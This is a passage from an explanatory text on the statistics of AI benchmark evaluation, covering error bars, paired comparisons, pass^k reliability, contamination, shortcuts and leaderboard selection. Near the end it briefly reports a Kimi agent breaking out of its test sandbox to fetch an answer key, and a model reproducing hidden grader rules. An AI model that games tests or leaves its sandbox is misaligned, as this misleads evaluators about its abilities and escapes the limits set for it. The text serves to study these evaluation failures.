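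The expected score defined earlier averages a model's success over the intended inputs. Because a model can solve an item on one run and fail it on the next, the target has to average over the model's own randomness as well:

$$\mu=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}[s(x,\epsilon)]$$

Here $\epsilon$ stands for everything that chance decides during a run, such as which tokens the sampling rule picks. The inner average, written $p(x)$ below, is the model's probability of solving item $x$. The benchmark score estimates $\mu$ from $n$ items with one answer each:

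$$\hat\mu=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s(x_i,\epsilon_i)$$

To work out how good this estimate is, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items as a random sample from a much larger population of possible items. Each result is then 1 with probability $\mu$ and 0 otherwise, so its variance is $\mu(1-\mu)$. The variances of independent results add up, which gives $n\mu(1-\mu)$ for the number of correct answers. Dividing that number by $n$ to get the score divides the variance by $n^2$. The square root of the result is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between the score and $\mu$:

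$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{n}}$$

Nobody knows $\mu$, so testers use the observed score instead. For 370 correct answers out of 500, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.74\times0.26/500}$, or about 2 points. In a large sample, the score falls within 1.96 standard errors of $\mu$ about 95% of the time, so the tester reports 74%, plus or minus 3.8 points. If the tester repeated the test with many new sets of 500 items and computed an interval from each, about 95% of those intervals would contain $\mu$.

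Halving the margin of error takes four times as many items. Even the 92.8% score on GSM8K's 1,319 problems has a margin of 1.4 points, if we treat those problems as a random sample.

### Running the test more than once

A tester who can't get more items can still collect several answers to each one. With $K$ answers per item, the variance of the score has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu)=\frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}[p(x)]+\frac{\mathbb{E}[p(x)(1-p(x))]}{K}\right)$$

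The first part arises because some items are harder than others, and the tester may have drawn an easy or a hard set. The second comes from randomness in the model's answers, and only this part shrinks as $K$ grows. In Miller's example, the success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes the first part 1/12 and the second 1/6. Four answers per item then halve the variance, and adding more can reduce it by at most two thirds in total. For 500 items, the standard error falls from 2.2 points with one answer per item to 1.6 with four, and more answers cannot bring it below 1.3.

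Treating four answers to each of 500 items as 2,000 independent results would understate the standard error. It would give 1.1 points, which is lower than the standard error could be even with unlimited answers to each item.

On multiple-choice items that need no written reasoning, the tester can remove the variance caused by the model's randomness by recording the probability that the model gives to the correct option. Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 for this purpose. In his true-or-false example, doing so turns every success probability above one half into 1 and every other into 0, which removes the model's randomness but triples the variance between items, from 1/12 to 1/4. It can also change the average score, which rises from 67% at temperature 1 to 75% at temperature 0 if the success probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1.

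### Comparing two models item by item

Suppose a second model gets 355 of the same 500 items right, or 71%. If we ignore the fact that both models answered the same items, the variances of the two scores add up, and the standard error of the 3-point difference is 2.8 points. The results for individual items tell us more:

| | Second model right | Second model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First model right | 330 | 40 |
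| First model wrong | 25 | 105 |

Subtract the second model's result from the first's on each item. The difference is 1 on 40 items, −1 on 25 and 0 on the other 435. Its average is 0.03 and its variance is $65/500-0.03^2$, or about 0.129, so the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.129}{500}}\approx 0.016$$

or 1.6 points. The 95% interval for the first model's lead now runs from about −0.1 to 6.1 points, whereas the cruder method gave −2.5 to 8.5. The lead is probably real, but 500 items don't quite establish it.

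Pairing helps because the same items tend to be hard for both models. If their successes were unrelated, the models would disagree on about 200 items instead of 65, and pairing would gain nothing. If the first model had solved 20 items that the second missed, and the second had solved 5 that the first missed, both models' scores and error bars would be unchanged, but the standard error of the difference would be 1.0 point and the 3-point lead would be clear. So overlapping error bars do not show that two models are equally good. Outsiders can make the paired comparison only if they have each model's results on every item, which a published percentage doesn't include.

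*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025), a paper from Meta, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models this way. With paired results, the models' randomness usually contributed more uncertainty than the choice of items did, so repeating the test was worthwhile. In the paper's example, two models each solve about half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval. The smallest difference that an unpaired comparison can detect between them is about 11 points. Either pairing or averaging over repeated answers reduces this to 8, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

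A tester can also work out beforehand how many items a comparison needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of $\delta$ at the usual 5% significance level, the number is roughly

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,v}{\delta^2}$$

where $v$ is the variance of the item-by-item differences. For the two models above, with $v=0.129$, detecting a lead of 3 points takes about 1,100 items. Miller's own example gives 969, but it contains a slip. Under his assumptions, which include a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' success probabilities, $v$ should be 1/12, and he uses 1/9. The corrected figure is about 730, and it applies only if the tester can read off each model's exact probability of success. With one sampled answer per item, $v$ rises to 5/12 and the number to about 3,600. His advice that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions is therefore, if anything, modest.

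### Related items

All these formulas assume that the tester drew the items independently. Many benchmarks instead ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong. Miller corrects for this by adding a term for every pair of items in the same group $c$:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}}=\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}^2+\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{c}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\ne i}(s_{i,c}-\bar s)(s_{j,c}-\bar s)}$$

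When answers within a group tend to be right or wrong together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. Suppose the 500 items were five questions on each of 100 passages, with a correlation of 0.3 between answers about the same passage. The variance would be 2.2 times as large, and the margin would widen from 3.8 points to 5.7. If the answers about each passage were always all right or all wrong, the margin would be the same as for a test of 100 independent items.

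The correction can be large. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions on only 588 passages. Miller found a corrected standard error of 1.34 points for an Anthropic model, three times the 0.44 from the simple formula. On MGSM, which has the same 250 mathematics problems in several languages, the correction nearly doubled the standard error. On RACE-H, it added only 10%.

### Small test sets

Benchmarks that need expert writers often have fewer than a hundred items, and the 1.96 rule is less accurate for them. The rule relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, checked the rule on simulated tests with known true success rates. At 100 items, intervals that should have contained the true rate 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time, and the shortfall was larger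 for smaller sets.

The rule fails most clearly for scores near 0% or 100%. If a model answers all 20 items correctly, the rule gives a score of 100% plus or minus zero, although 20 items are too few to show that the model never makes mistakes. The Wilson interval, a 1927 formula included in standard software, gives a range of 84% to 100%.

A Bayesian calculation gives almost the same answer. It starts from a prior, a statement of how plausible each success rate was before the test, and updates it with the results. Bowyer and colleagues use a uniform prior, which treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. After $S$ successes on $N$ items, the updated probabilities follow a Beta distribution:

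$$\mu\mid S \sim \mathrm{Beta}(1+S,\;1+N-S)$$

For 20 out of 20, the middle 95% of this distribution runs from 84% to 99.9%. For 370 out of 500, it runs from about 70% to 78%, which matches the ordinary interval to the nearest percentage point, so using this method has no disadvantage when the test set is large.

For a single score on independent items, the Wilson interval is as good as the Bayesian one and needs no prior. The Bayesian approach is more useful for small tests with grouped items or paired models, where Bowyer and colleagues found that the other methods they tried gave intervals that were too narrow. It also gives the probability that one model is better than another, which is roughly 97% for the two models above.

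Bayesian intervals depend on the choice of prior, which is a common objection to them. The main simulations by Bowyer and colleagues favoured the Bayesian method, because they drew the true success rates from the same distribution that it assumed. But when the researchers repeated the simulations with models that were mostly good or mostly bad, without changing the prior, the Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as the usual ones.

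### What the error bar leaves out

An error bar covers only the kinds of variation included in its calculation. Some testers run a benchmark several times and report the spread of the scores. Wang points out that this spread leaves out variation from the choice of items, because every run uses the same ones. It is the right measure only when those items are all that matters, as in a driving theory test with published questions.

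*Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) proposes a Bayesian interval with this limit. The interval describes how well a model does on a fixed set of questions, and it narrows towards zero as the number of runs grows. Suppose a model averages 50% over 80 runs of a 30-problem contest, and its success probabilities on the problems are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The margin of error is about 1.6 points for its average on those 30 problems, but about 10 points if the same average is used to estimate how it would do on similar contests. In the NIST terms described earlier, the first margin is for benchmark accuracy and the second is for generalized accuracy.

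Neither margin covers a biased sample or a faulty grader. With either, adding items would only narrow the error bar around the wrong score. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) lists other choices that can change how AI agents rank, including the mix of difficulties, the software that runs the test and the judge that grades it. Testers can measure the effect of these choices only by varying them.

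### Once in k tries, or every time

An average also hides how a model's successes are distributed. Two measures based on repeated tries show more. Pass@k is the probability of at least one success in $k$ tries, and pass^k is the probability of success in all $k$. For an item with success probability $p$ and independent tries,

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k,\qquad \text{pass}^k=p^k$$

The benchmark's figure is the average over items. Here are three hypothetical models that each succeed on 90% of tries:

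| Success probabilities | Average | Pass@5 | Pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on every item | 90% | above 99.9% | 59% |
| 1 on half the items, 0.8 on the rest | 90% | above 99.9% | 66% |
| 1 on nine tenths of the items, 0 on the rest | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Nobody can work out pass^5 from the 90% alone, so a tester has to run each item several times. With $c$ successes in $n$ tries, the standard estimates are

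$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k}=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},\qquad \widehat{\text{pass}^k}=\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

These count how many of the possible sets of $k$ tries from the $n$ contain at least one success, or only successes. If a model succeeds on 5 of 6 tries, only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four leave out the failure, so the estimate of pass^4 is 33%. Raising 5/6 to the fourth power gives 48%, but this method's estimates are too high on average. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) adds that earlier tries must not affect later ones. For example, if an agent has already refunded a customer on its first try, the second try is a different task.

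Pass@k suits tasks where something, such as a proof checker, can pick out the correct answer. Without such a check, it gives too much credit to guessing. For example, a model that picks at random among four options has a pass@10 of 94%. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that pass@k also doesn't predict or set an upper limit on what the model could do after more training. Pass^k is the better measure when every try has consequences, as when an agent handles customers' money.

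Pass@k can also need many tries before it ranks models consistently. Hariri and colleagues ran eleven models up to 80 times on four sets of contest problems. On one set, rankings by pass@k took about 70 tries on average to settle into the final order, compared with 44 for their Bayesian estimate. However, the final order was the Bayesian estimate's ranking after 80 tries, which with a uniform prior matches the ranking by average accuracy. The comparison therefore favoured average accuracy, and pass@k might legitimately rank models differently because it measures something else.

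### Easy questions, asked again and again

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) tests how consistently models answer questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Its 544 questions form 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that change the names, wording or layout. Eighteen models answered every question six times without tools. The main measure, family pass^4, is the probability that a model would get all 16 answers right if it answered each question in a family four times.

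| Model | One try | Four tries at one question | All 16 in a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |

The first five rows show the best models, which averaged 86% on the strictest measure. Claude Opus 5.5 ranked twelfth. It was less than 7 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try but 29 points behind over a whole family, partly because it refused to answer some questions.

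If GPT-6.2 Astra had a 97.8% chance of answering each question correctly on every try, it would get all 16 tries right on only 70% of questions. It actually did so on 92.4%, because its errors were concentrated on a few questions that it nearly always got wrong. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on all six tries, and the rest from questions that it answered correctly only sometimes.

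Kelly and colleagues conclude that the models rarely lack the underlying capability, because the best ones solve at least one question in nearly every family. This standard is generous, since one success in 16 tries is enough. On the mapping view, a model lacks the capability in the part of the domain represented by a question it always fails, even if it can answer a close variant. It is better described as unreliable on questions it sometimes gets right.

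More reasoning helped mainly with text and symbols. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its family score from 55% to 98% on mathematical and symbolic questions, but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones. Visual perception errors made up 73% of all wrong answers.

The writers kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong, so these scores do not estimate how often models fail at everyday tasks. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the writers had finished, but the researchers also used answers from tested models to check the questions and choose which variants to drop. People got 90.8% of the original questions right, but each person answered a question only once and nobody tested them on the variants, so we don't know whether a person would beat 86% on the strictest measure.

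### Agents that have to succeed every time

Consistency matters more for agents, which can change records or spend money. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. A simulated customer talked to the agent, and software then checked the company's records for missing, wrong or extra changes. Each agent tried every task 20 times, with the records reset before each try.

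| Model | One try | All 20 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

Claude Opus 5 led Kimi-K3 by 9 points on a single try but by 30 points when an agent had to complete a task on all 20 tries. Qwen3.8-27B completed 89% of the tasks at least once but only 11% every time. If a company handed over only the tasks that an agent always completes and kept people on the rest, it could hand over nearly half of the tasks to Claude Opus 5 but fewer than a fifth to Kimi-K3.

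Repeated attempts at the same task add less precision than the same number of independent attempts would. Claude Opus 5 made 10,140 attempts, and treating them as independent would give a standard error of about 0.5 points. Li and colleagues report 1.9 points because they account for the attempts covering only 507 different tasks.

To see whether newer models are more consistent, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. This is a fuller account of the Princeton work mentioned earlier. They ran each task five times and measured consistency separately from accuracy:

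$$C=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\bigl[1-4q_t(1-q_t)\bigr]$$

Here $T$ is the number of tasks and $q_t$ is the share of successful runs on task $t$. A task contributes 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and close to 0 if it succeeds about half the time. An agent that fails every task therefore gets a perfect consistency score, so the measure is useful only alongside accuracy. With only five runs, the measure also overstates consistency. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every run would score 0.2 on average, although its true consistency is 0.

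Consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Results varied between runs even though the researchers set the temperature to 0 wherever a model allowed it. Small rounding differences and server load at the provider can still change an answer. Overall reliability, which also includes robustness to changed conditions and how well agents predict their own failures, improved only a little over the two years. It rose moderately on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, and hardly at all on GAIA, a set of research and file-handling tasks.

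Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that they used only two benchmarks, with a single harness for each. Their τ-bench results come from just 26 tasks, because they left out 24 that contained errors. On a single run of 26 tasks, an agent that succeeds 80% of the time has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. The τ-bench trend is therefore weaker evidence than the trend on GAIA, which has 165 tasks.

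## Checking what produced the correct answers

Even getting every item right on every try doesn't show that a model is doing the intended task, since a model that had stored the answer key would do the same. A score shows only that the model's outputs match the intended mapping on the test items, and other mappings may give the same outputs on those items. The model may have memorised the answers because its training data contained test items (contamination). It may be using a shortcut, a rule that gives correct answers on the test items but differs from the intended mapping elsewhere. Or it may have found a way to pass the grader's checks without doing the task.

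### Changing the question, then only the wording

Harding and Sharadin's definition of a capability requires that the output be directed at the task. They propose a behavioural test for this, in which the output should change when the tester changes the query but not when the tester only rewords it. For example, if a model answers "What is 23 + 34?" with 57 by adding, its answer should change when the tester replaces 23 with 24, but not when the tester replaces "+" with "plus".

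The test distinguishes addition from the earlier case of a model told to output 57 whatever the question, and from that of a model told to output a random number between 50 and 60:

| Prompt | Replace 23 with 24 | Replace "+" with "plus" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 58 | 57 | Meets both conditions |
| "Output 57" and the question | 57 | 57 | Fails the first |
| "Output a random number" and the question | Varies | Varies | Fails the second |

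The tester can check the rival explanation in the same way. If the model is only following the instruction to output 57, changing 57 to 62 should change the answer to 62, and replacing "output" with "say" should not affect the answer.

An output can pass the test and still be wrong. The system that never carries answers 47 to 28 + 29 and 46 to 27 + 29, so it counts as attempting addition and failing. A model that had memorised 23 + 34 = 57 and guessed at every other sum would also usually meet the first condition by accident, because its answer would change when the numbers changed. The tester should therefore also check whether the new answers are right.

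Harding and Sharadin build the test into a protocol for deciding whether a model has a capability:

1. Decide what counts as a query and as success, and generate many queries.
2. Choose several sets of test conditions.
3. Under each set, turn every query into an input and record the output.
4. Apply a test chosen in advance, such as the behavioural test, and discard the outputs that were not directed at the task.
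5. If the model reliably succeeds on the remaining queries under at least one set of conditions, it has the capability. If it does so under none, it lacks it.

The evidence is weaker when the fourth step discards many outputs, because the verdict then depends on a narrow range of queries.

Harding and Sharadin admit several limits. For some tasks, such as translation, almost any change to the input changes the query, so the second condition is hard to apply. It is also unclear how much rewording makes an item new to a model that has memorised the original. Researchers cannot use behaviour to distinguish two capabilities that would produce the same outputs in all circumstances. More generally, any set of outputs is compatible with several explanations. Researchers can't rule these out with the assumptions they make about people, because they understand little of how models work inside. They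 may have to examine and alter the model's internal representations instead.

### A shortcut that an ordinary test missed

A well-known example of a shortcut comes from language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge." A program that answers yes whenever the first sentence contains all the words of the second gets this right without considering word order. It also wrongly answers yes when the first sentence is "The actor was paid by the judge."

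In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models had learned this rule from MNLI, a standard dataset for the task. Its training set had 2,158 examples that supported the rule and only 261 that contradicted it. They built a test called HANS with 30,000 sentence pairs. The rule gives yes for every pair, but the correct answer is no for half of them.

BERT, one of the leading models at the time, scored 84% on MNLI's own test set. On HANS, it was right on 95% to 99% of the pairs where the answer was yes, depending on the type of pair, but on only 4% to 16% of those where it was no. Its average over all the pairs was about 55%, which looks like guessing. The researchers could see the rule only because they scored the yes and no pairs separately. People found HANS hard too, but their mistakes did not follow the rule. Online workers scored 75% on the yes pairs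 and 77% on the no pairs.

McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 similar pairs to the training data. BERT's accuracy on HANS rose to nearly 100%, while its MNLI score rose only from 84.1% to 84.4%. MNLI scores could therefore hardly distinguish a model that relied on the shortcut from one that didn't. The retrained model may also have learned new shortcuts. In a follow-up, the researchers left passive sentences with the answer yes out of training. BERT then got all of these wrong, probably because every passive sentence with full word overlap in its training data had the answer no.

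### Memorised test sets

A common way to look for memorisation is to give a model part of a dataset and ask for the rest. Kıcıman and colleagues did this in 2023 with the Tübingen cause-effect pairs, 108 pairs of variables for which a model must say which one causes the other. According to *Emerging Synergies in Causality and Deep Generative Models* (2023), GPT-4 filled in 61% of the missing cells correctly and reproduced 25% of the rows without error. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 58% and 19%.

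Harding and Sharadin say GPT-4 had "largely memorised" the dataset, while the survey concludes that memorisation only marginally influenced models' causal reasoning. The recall test can't settle this, because a model that has seen a row may still work out the answer without using that row. Even without contamination, high accuracy on these pairs would be weak evidence of causal inference. *Causal Parrots* (2023) points out that the dataset's makers do not guarantee that all the answers are correct.

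Researchers can measure the effect of contamination directly if they control the training data. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (2026), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues trained small models on web text mixed with between 0 and 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems. Scores changed little with up to about 10 copies, but jumped at about 100. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the models solved at most 0.04% of them, so they had memorised the text and learned no usable mathematics from it.

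These models had at most 344 million parameters and could solve almost none of the problems without contamination, so the experiment can't show whether a more capable model would learn something general from the solutions. In addition, 100 copies of the test set made up about 2% of the biggest model's training text, far more than a test set would normally occupy in a commercial model's training data.

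Outsiders usually have to look for indirect signs of contamination in commercial models. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy (2026) checked 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and classed 13.8% as contaminated. The highest rate, 66.7% in philosophy, may rest on very few questions, since the sample averaged nine per subject. Reddy estimated that contamination raised accuracy by 3 to 5.4 percentage points, depending on the subject area.

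### Models that recite the test

Some recent models give much clearer evidence of contamination. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) describes giving base models a few solved examples and a test question, then letting them keep writing after they had answered. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, wrote out other questions from the same test set, in order and with their answers. On HumanEval's programming problems, it also reproduced a typo ("examble"), although none of this text was in the prompt.

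The researchers counted an item as leaked only if a model reproduced the whole question and its reference answer. They then recalculated each model's score with every leaked item marked wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last among four models. The others lost between 1.3 and 5.0 points.

This adjustment is a penalty for leakage, and it tells us little about what the model can do. If a model has recited 80% of a test, its adjusted score can't exceed 20% even if it could solve every problem unaided. The published figures also allow a different calculation, shown in the last column:

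| Benchmark | Items ERNIE recited | Original score | Score with recited items marked wrong | Accuracy on the other items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 96.3% | 100% | 3.7% | 100% (6 items) |
| OpenBookQA | 85.4% | 98.6% | 14.2% | About 97% |
| GSM8K | 80.1% | 91.2% | 17.2% | Just over 86% |

On GSM8K, the model solved about 92% of the problems it had recited and just over 86% of the rest, so the fall to 17.2% greatly exaggerates how much the model depended on recitation. But the 86% isn't a reliable estimate of how well the model solves problems it has not seen, because it may have trained on some of those problems without reciting them word for word. Measuring that would require new problems.

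### Rewritten tasks and hidden rules

New or altered items give a more direct test. MaxxBench takes 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a benchmark for coding agents, and changes their requirements or starting code. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 75.8% of the original tasks and 62.5% of the modified ones, while Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. These drops are striking because, according to Epoch AI, DeepSWE's tasks were written from scratch and their solutions were kept out of the public projects to limit contamination.

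The modified tasks might simply be harder, though. A model whose training ended before DeepSWE appeared would be a useful control. If it lost 5 points on the modified tasks and a newer model lost 15, greater difficulty would probably explain about 5 of the newer model's 15 points, and familiarity with the originals could explain the rest. That familiarity could come from training on the test items, or from developers using similar tasks to tune the model to the benchmark's style, which people in the field call benchmaxxing.

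Kimi K3.1 Pro also seemed to reproduce rules that appeared only in hidden tests. One task in Terminal-Bench 4.0, another benchmark for agents, requires a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale. When the researchers prompted the model to list its instructions, the list included the four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks, which are not in the task. While solving tasks normally, the model output possible hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor, Kimi K3.

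A language model identified these cases, and some may be sensible guesses, since harmony textbooks give standard vocal ranges. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also reports a finding by Schaeffer and Räuker that is harder to explain as guessing. When they edited a task so that it contradicted a hidden rule, the model being tested kept applying the old rule.

Agents can also exploit the test environment. The Next Web's *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) describes an agent that fetched the answer key from the internet instead of solving the task. A grader that checks only the final answer would count this as a success, although it shows an ability to find answers online rather than the ability the test was meant to measure.

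### The rise and fall of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, took its problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Some of its tests rejected correct fixes, and some of its problem descriptions left out necessary details. To fix these flaws, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, with three engineers reviewing each one. It kept 500 and released them in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of coding ability in developers' announcements of new models.

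By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details of the solution that the description didn't specify. One problem's tests required a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned. In another 26, the tests checked for additional features that weren't in the description.

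The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI deliberately chose problems that a model often failed. Still, the 82 problems it found are 16.4% of the full 500, and the problems it did not audit may include more. These results are compatible with METR's finding that the tests rarely rejected valid patches, because OpenAI looked for tests that could reject a correct solution, while METR looked at patches that had actually failed.

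OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems or solutions in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the description did not clearly ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled that Django, the software it was repairing, had added this parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2. The model could have learned that from Django's public release notes without seeing the benchmark.

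To look for stronger evidence, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. In one example, Gemini did so when given little more than the problem's identification number. GPT-5 could see the solutions and might have revealed them in its questions, so OpenAI had another model check the strongest cases for such leaks.

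OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark, and it stopped reporting scores on it. The examples OpenAI published show that exposure occurred, but it didn't say how many problems each model remembered, so we can't tell how much exposure raised the scores. The flawed tests made the problem worse. If a test requires a function name that the description omits, a model that remembers the original fix can pass, while one that solves the problem independently will probably fail.

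OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. The company's probe had found less contamination there, and no model had reproduced a complete fix. The recommendation lasted five months, according to *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026). OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of Pro's 731 public tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. Software had flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents and a researcher together judged 200 of them broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken.

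The best score on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the top model must have earned at least about 10 percentage points on broken tasks, even if it solved all the sound ones. Some broken tasks have tests that are too lenient, so an incomplete fix can pass. On others, the model may have guessed or remembered an unstated requirement.

Ganhotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had both mentioned signs of memorisation in footnotes to their coding scores, but kept reporting the scores. He argues that every leaderboard should publish an audit trail that includes the results of manual reviews, the tests' unstated requirements, checks for leaked items, and a second score on any cleaner part of the benchmark. He also criticises OpenAI for publishing its findings on the two benchmarks without the per-task labels that outsiders would need to recalculate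 old scores.

### Choosing which results to publish

A developer can also raise a published score by testing many versions of a model and reporting only the best. On Chatbot Arena, users compare answers from two models and vote for the one they prefer, and the votes determine each model's rating. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that a few companies had tested several versions privately and could withhold the results they didn't like. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

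As with picking the best of many prompts, luck inflates the result. The top rating among 27 equally good versions will on average be about two standard errors too high. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* cites two results for the same model with margins of error of 27 and about 20 points. These imply standard errors of about 14 and 10 points, so the best of 27 such results would be inflated by roughly 20 to 28 points. The inflation is smaller with more votes, and LMArena estimates it at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

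LMArena says the paper's figure of more than 100 points comes from a simulation with an arbitrarily chosen spread. It adds that votes cast after release remove the bias, and that all developers may test several versions, as capacity allows. It also promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the rating as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

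The organisers are right that fresh votes gradually correct for luck, but a version chosen because it suits voters' tastes would keep its advantage however many people voted. The software developer Simon Willison observes, for example, that answers with bulleted lists, or of a particular length, tend to do better. LMArena regards finding the best version as a legitimate use of the leaderboard. That is reasonable if the rating is meant to measure what voters prefer, but less so if people read it as a measure of capability.

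Both sides have an interest in the dispute. LMArena runs the leaderboard, and Willison quotes the paper's disclosure that some of its authors had submitted models from the AI company Cohere. LMArena says it helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in early 2025.

### Private, dated and rewritten items

Keeping items private makes it harder for them to enter training data, but a private test can still reward shortcuts. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, has a public leaderboard but publishes only sample questions that are not part of the test. It acknowledges that this makes results harder to reproduce. As with FrontierCode, outsiders can't check the grading, and a developer who hosts the model under test may receive the questions with every run.

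Private and public items may also differ in difficulty. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 solved 22.7% of the public tasks and 17.8% of those from private commercial code, while GPT-5 solved 23.1% and 14.9%. Scale AI treats the lower scores as a more realistic measure of how well models generalise. But the private code might be harder for any programmer, so the gaps alone cannot show how much contamination raised the public scores.

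Another approach is to use dated items and score each model only on those that appeared after its training ended. LiveCodeBench does this with programming problems. The method depends on knowing when training ended, which developers may not disclose for every stage. New problems can also closely resemble old ones, and one month's problems may be harder or easier than the previous month's. Someone also has to keep collecting new items, because later models will have the current ones in their training data.

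Software can generate new items much faster. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) describes a system that writes new questions from source material. The researchers hid one answer option and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to guess it. All three reproduced the hidden option less often than on existing benchmarks, which suggests less memorisation. But the researchers suspect that some generated questions contain patterns that help models guess. Rewriting existing items has a similar weakness, because a model can learn the template if every version follows the same one, as BERT may have done with HANS.

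Reviewing transcripts can reveal things that none of these methods would. A reviewer can see that an agent opened an answer key, or may notice that its reasoning mentions a requirement the task never stated. Reviewers can also find correct work that the tests rejected. Reading thousands of transcripts is slow, so testers often give the job to another model, which also makes mistakes. A memorised answer may leave no trace in the transcript, because a model can produce it without writing down where it came from.

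## Combining scores into a capability scale

Even a benchmark with sound items, a reliable grader and no leaked answers eventually becomes too easy. In January 2025, Phan and colleagues published *Humanity's Last Exam*, a test of expert-level questions from many academic fields. The best score on the full set was then 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2. The newer model could use tools, so part of the rise may come from different test conditions. Even so, the test is approaching saturation, where leading models score so high that a benchmark no longer separates them.

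A benchmark can compare models only while their scores are in the middle of its range. Very low scores are as uninformative as very high ones because, as Epoch AI points out, a bad model and an extremely bad one both score 0%. Models now pass through the middle quickly, so no single test spans a long period of progress. To track progress over longer periods, researchers have to put scores from different tests on a common scale.

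### Ability, difficulty and slope

Most attempts to build a capability scale use item response theory, a set of statistical methods from educational testing. It assigns each test taker an ability and each question a difficulty, and the chance of a correct answer depends on the gap between the two. Examiners infer these numbers from the pattern of right and wrong answers. This lets them compare a pupil who took a hard test with one who took an easy test, provided that other pupils took both.

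Epoch AI applies the same idea to whole benchmarks. A model with ability $\theta$ has an expected score of

$$\text{score}=\sigma\bigl(a(\theta-d)\bigr),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

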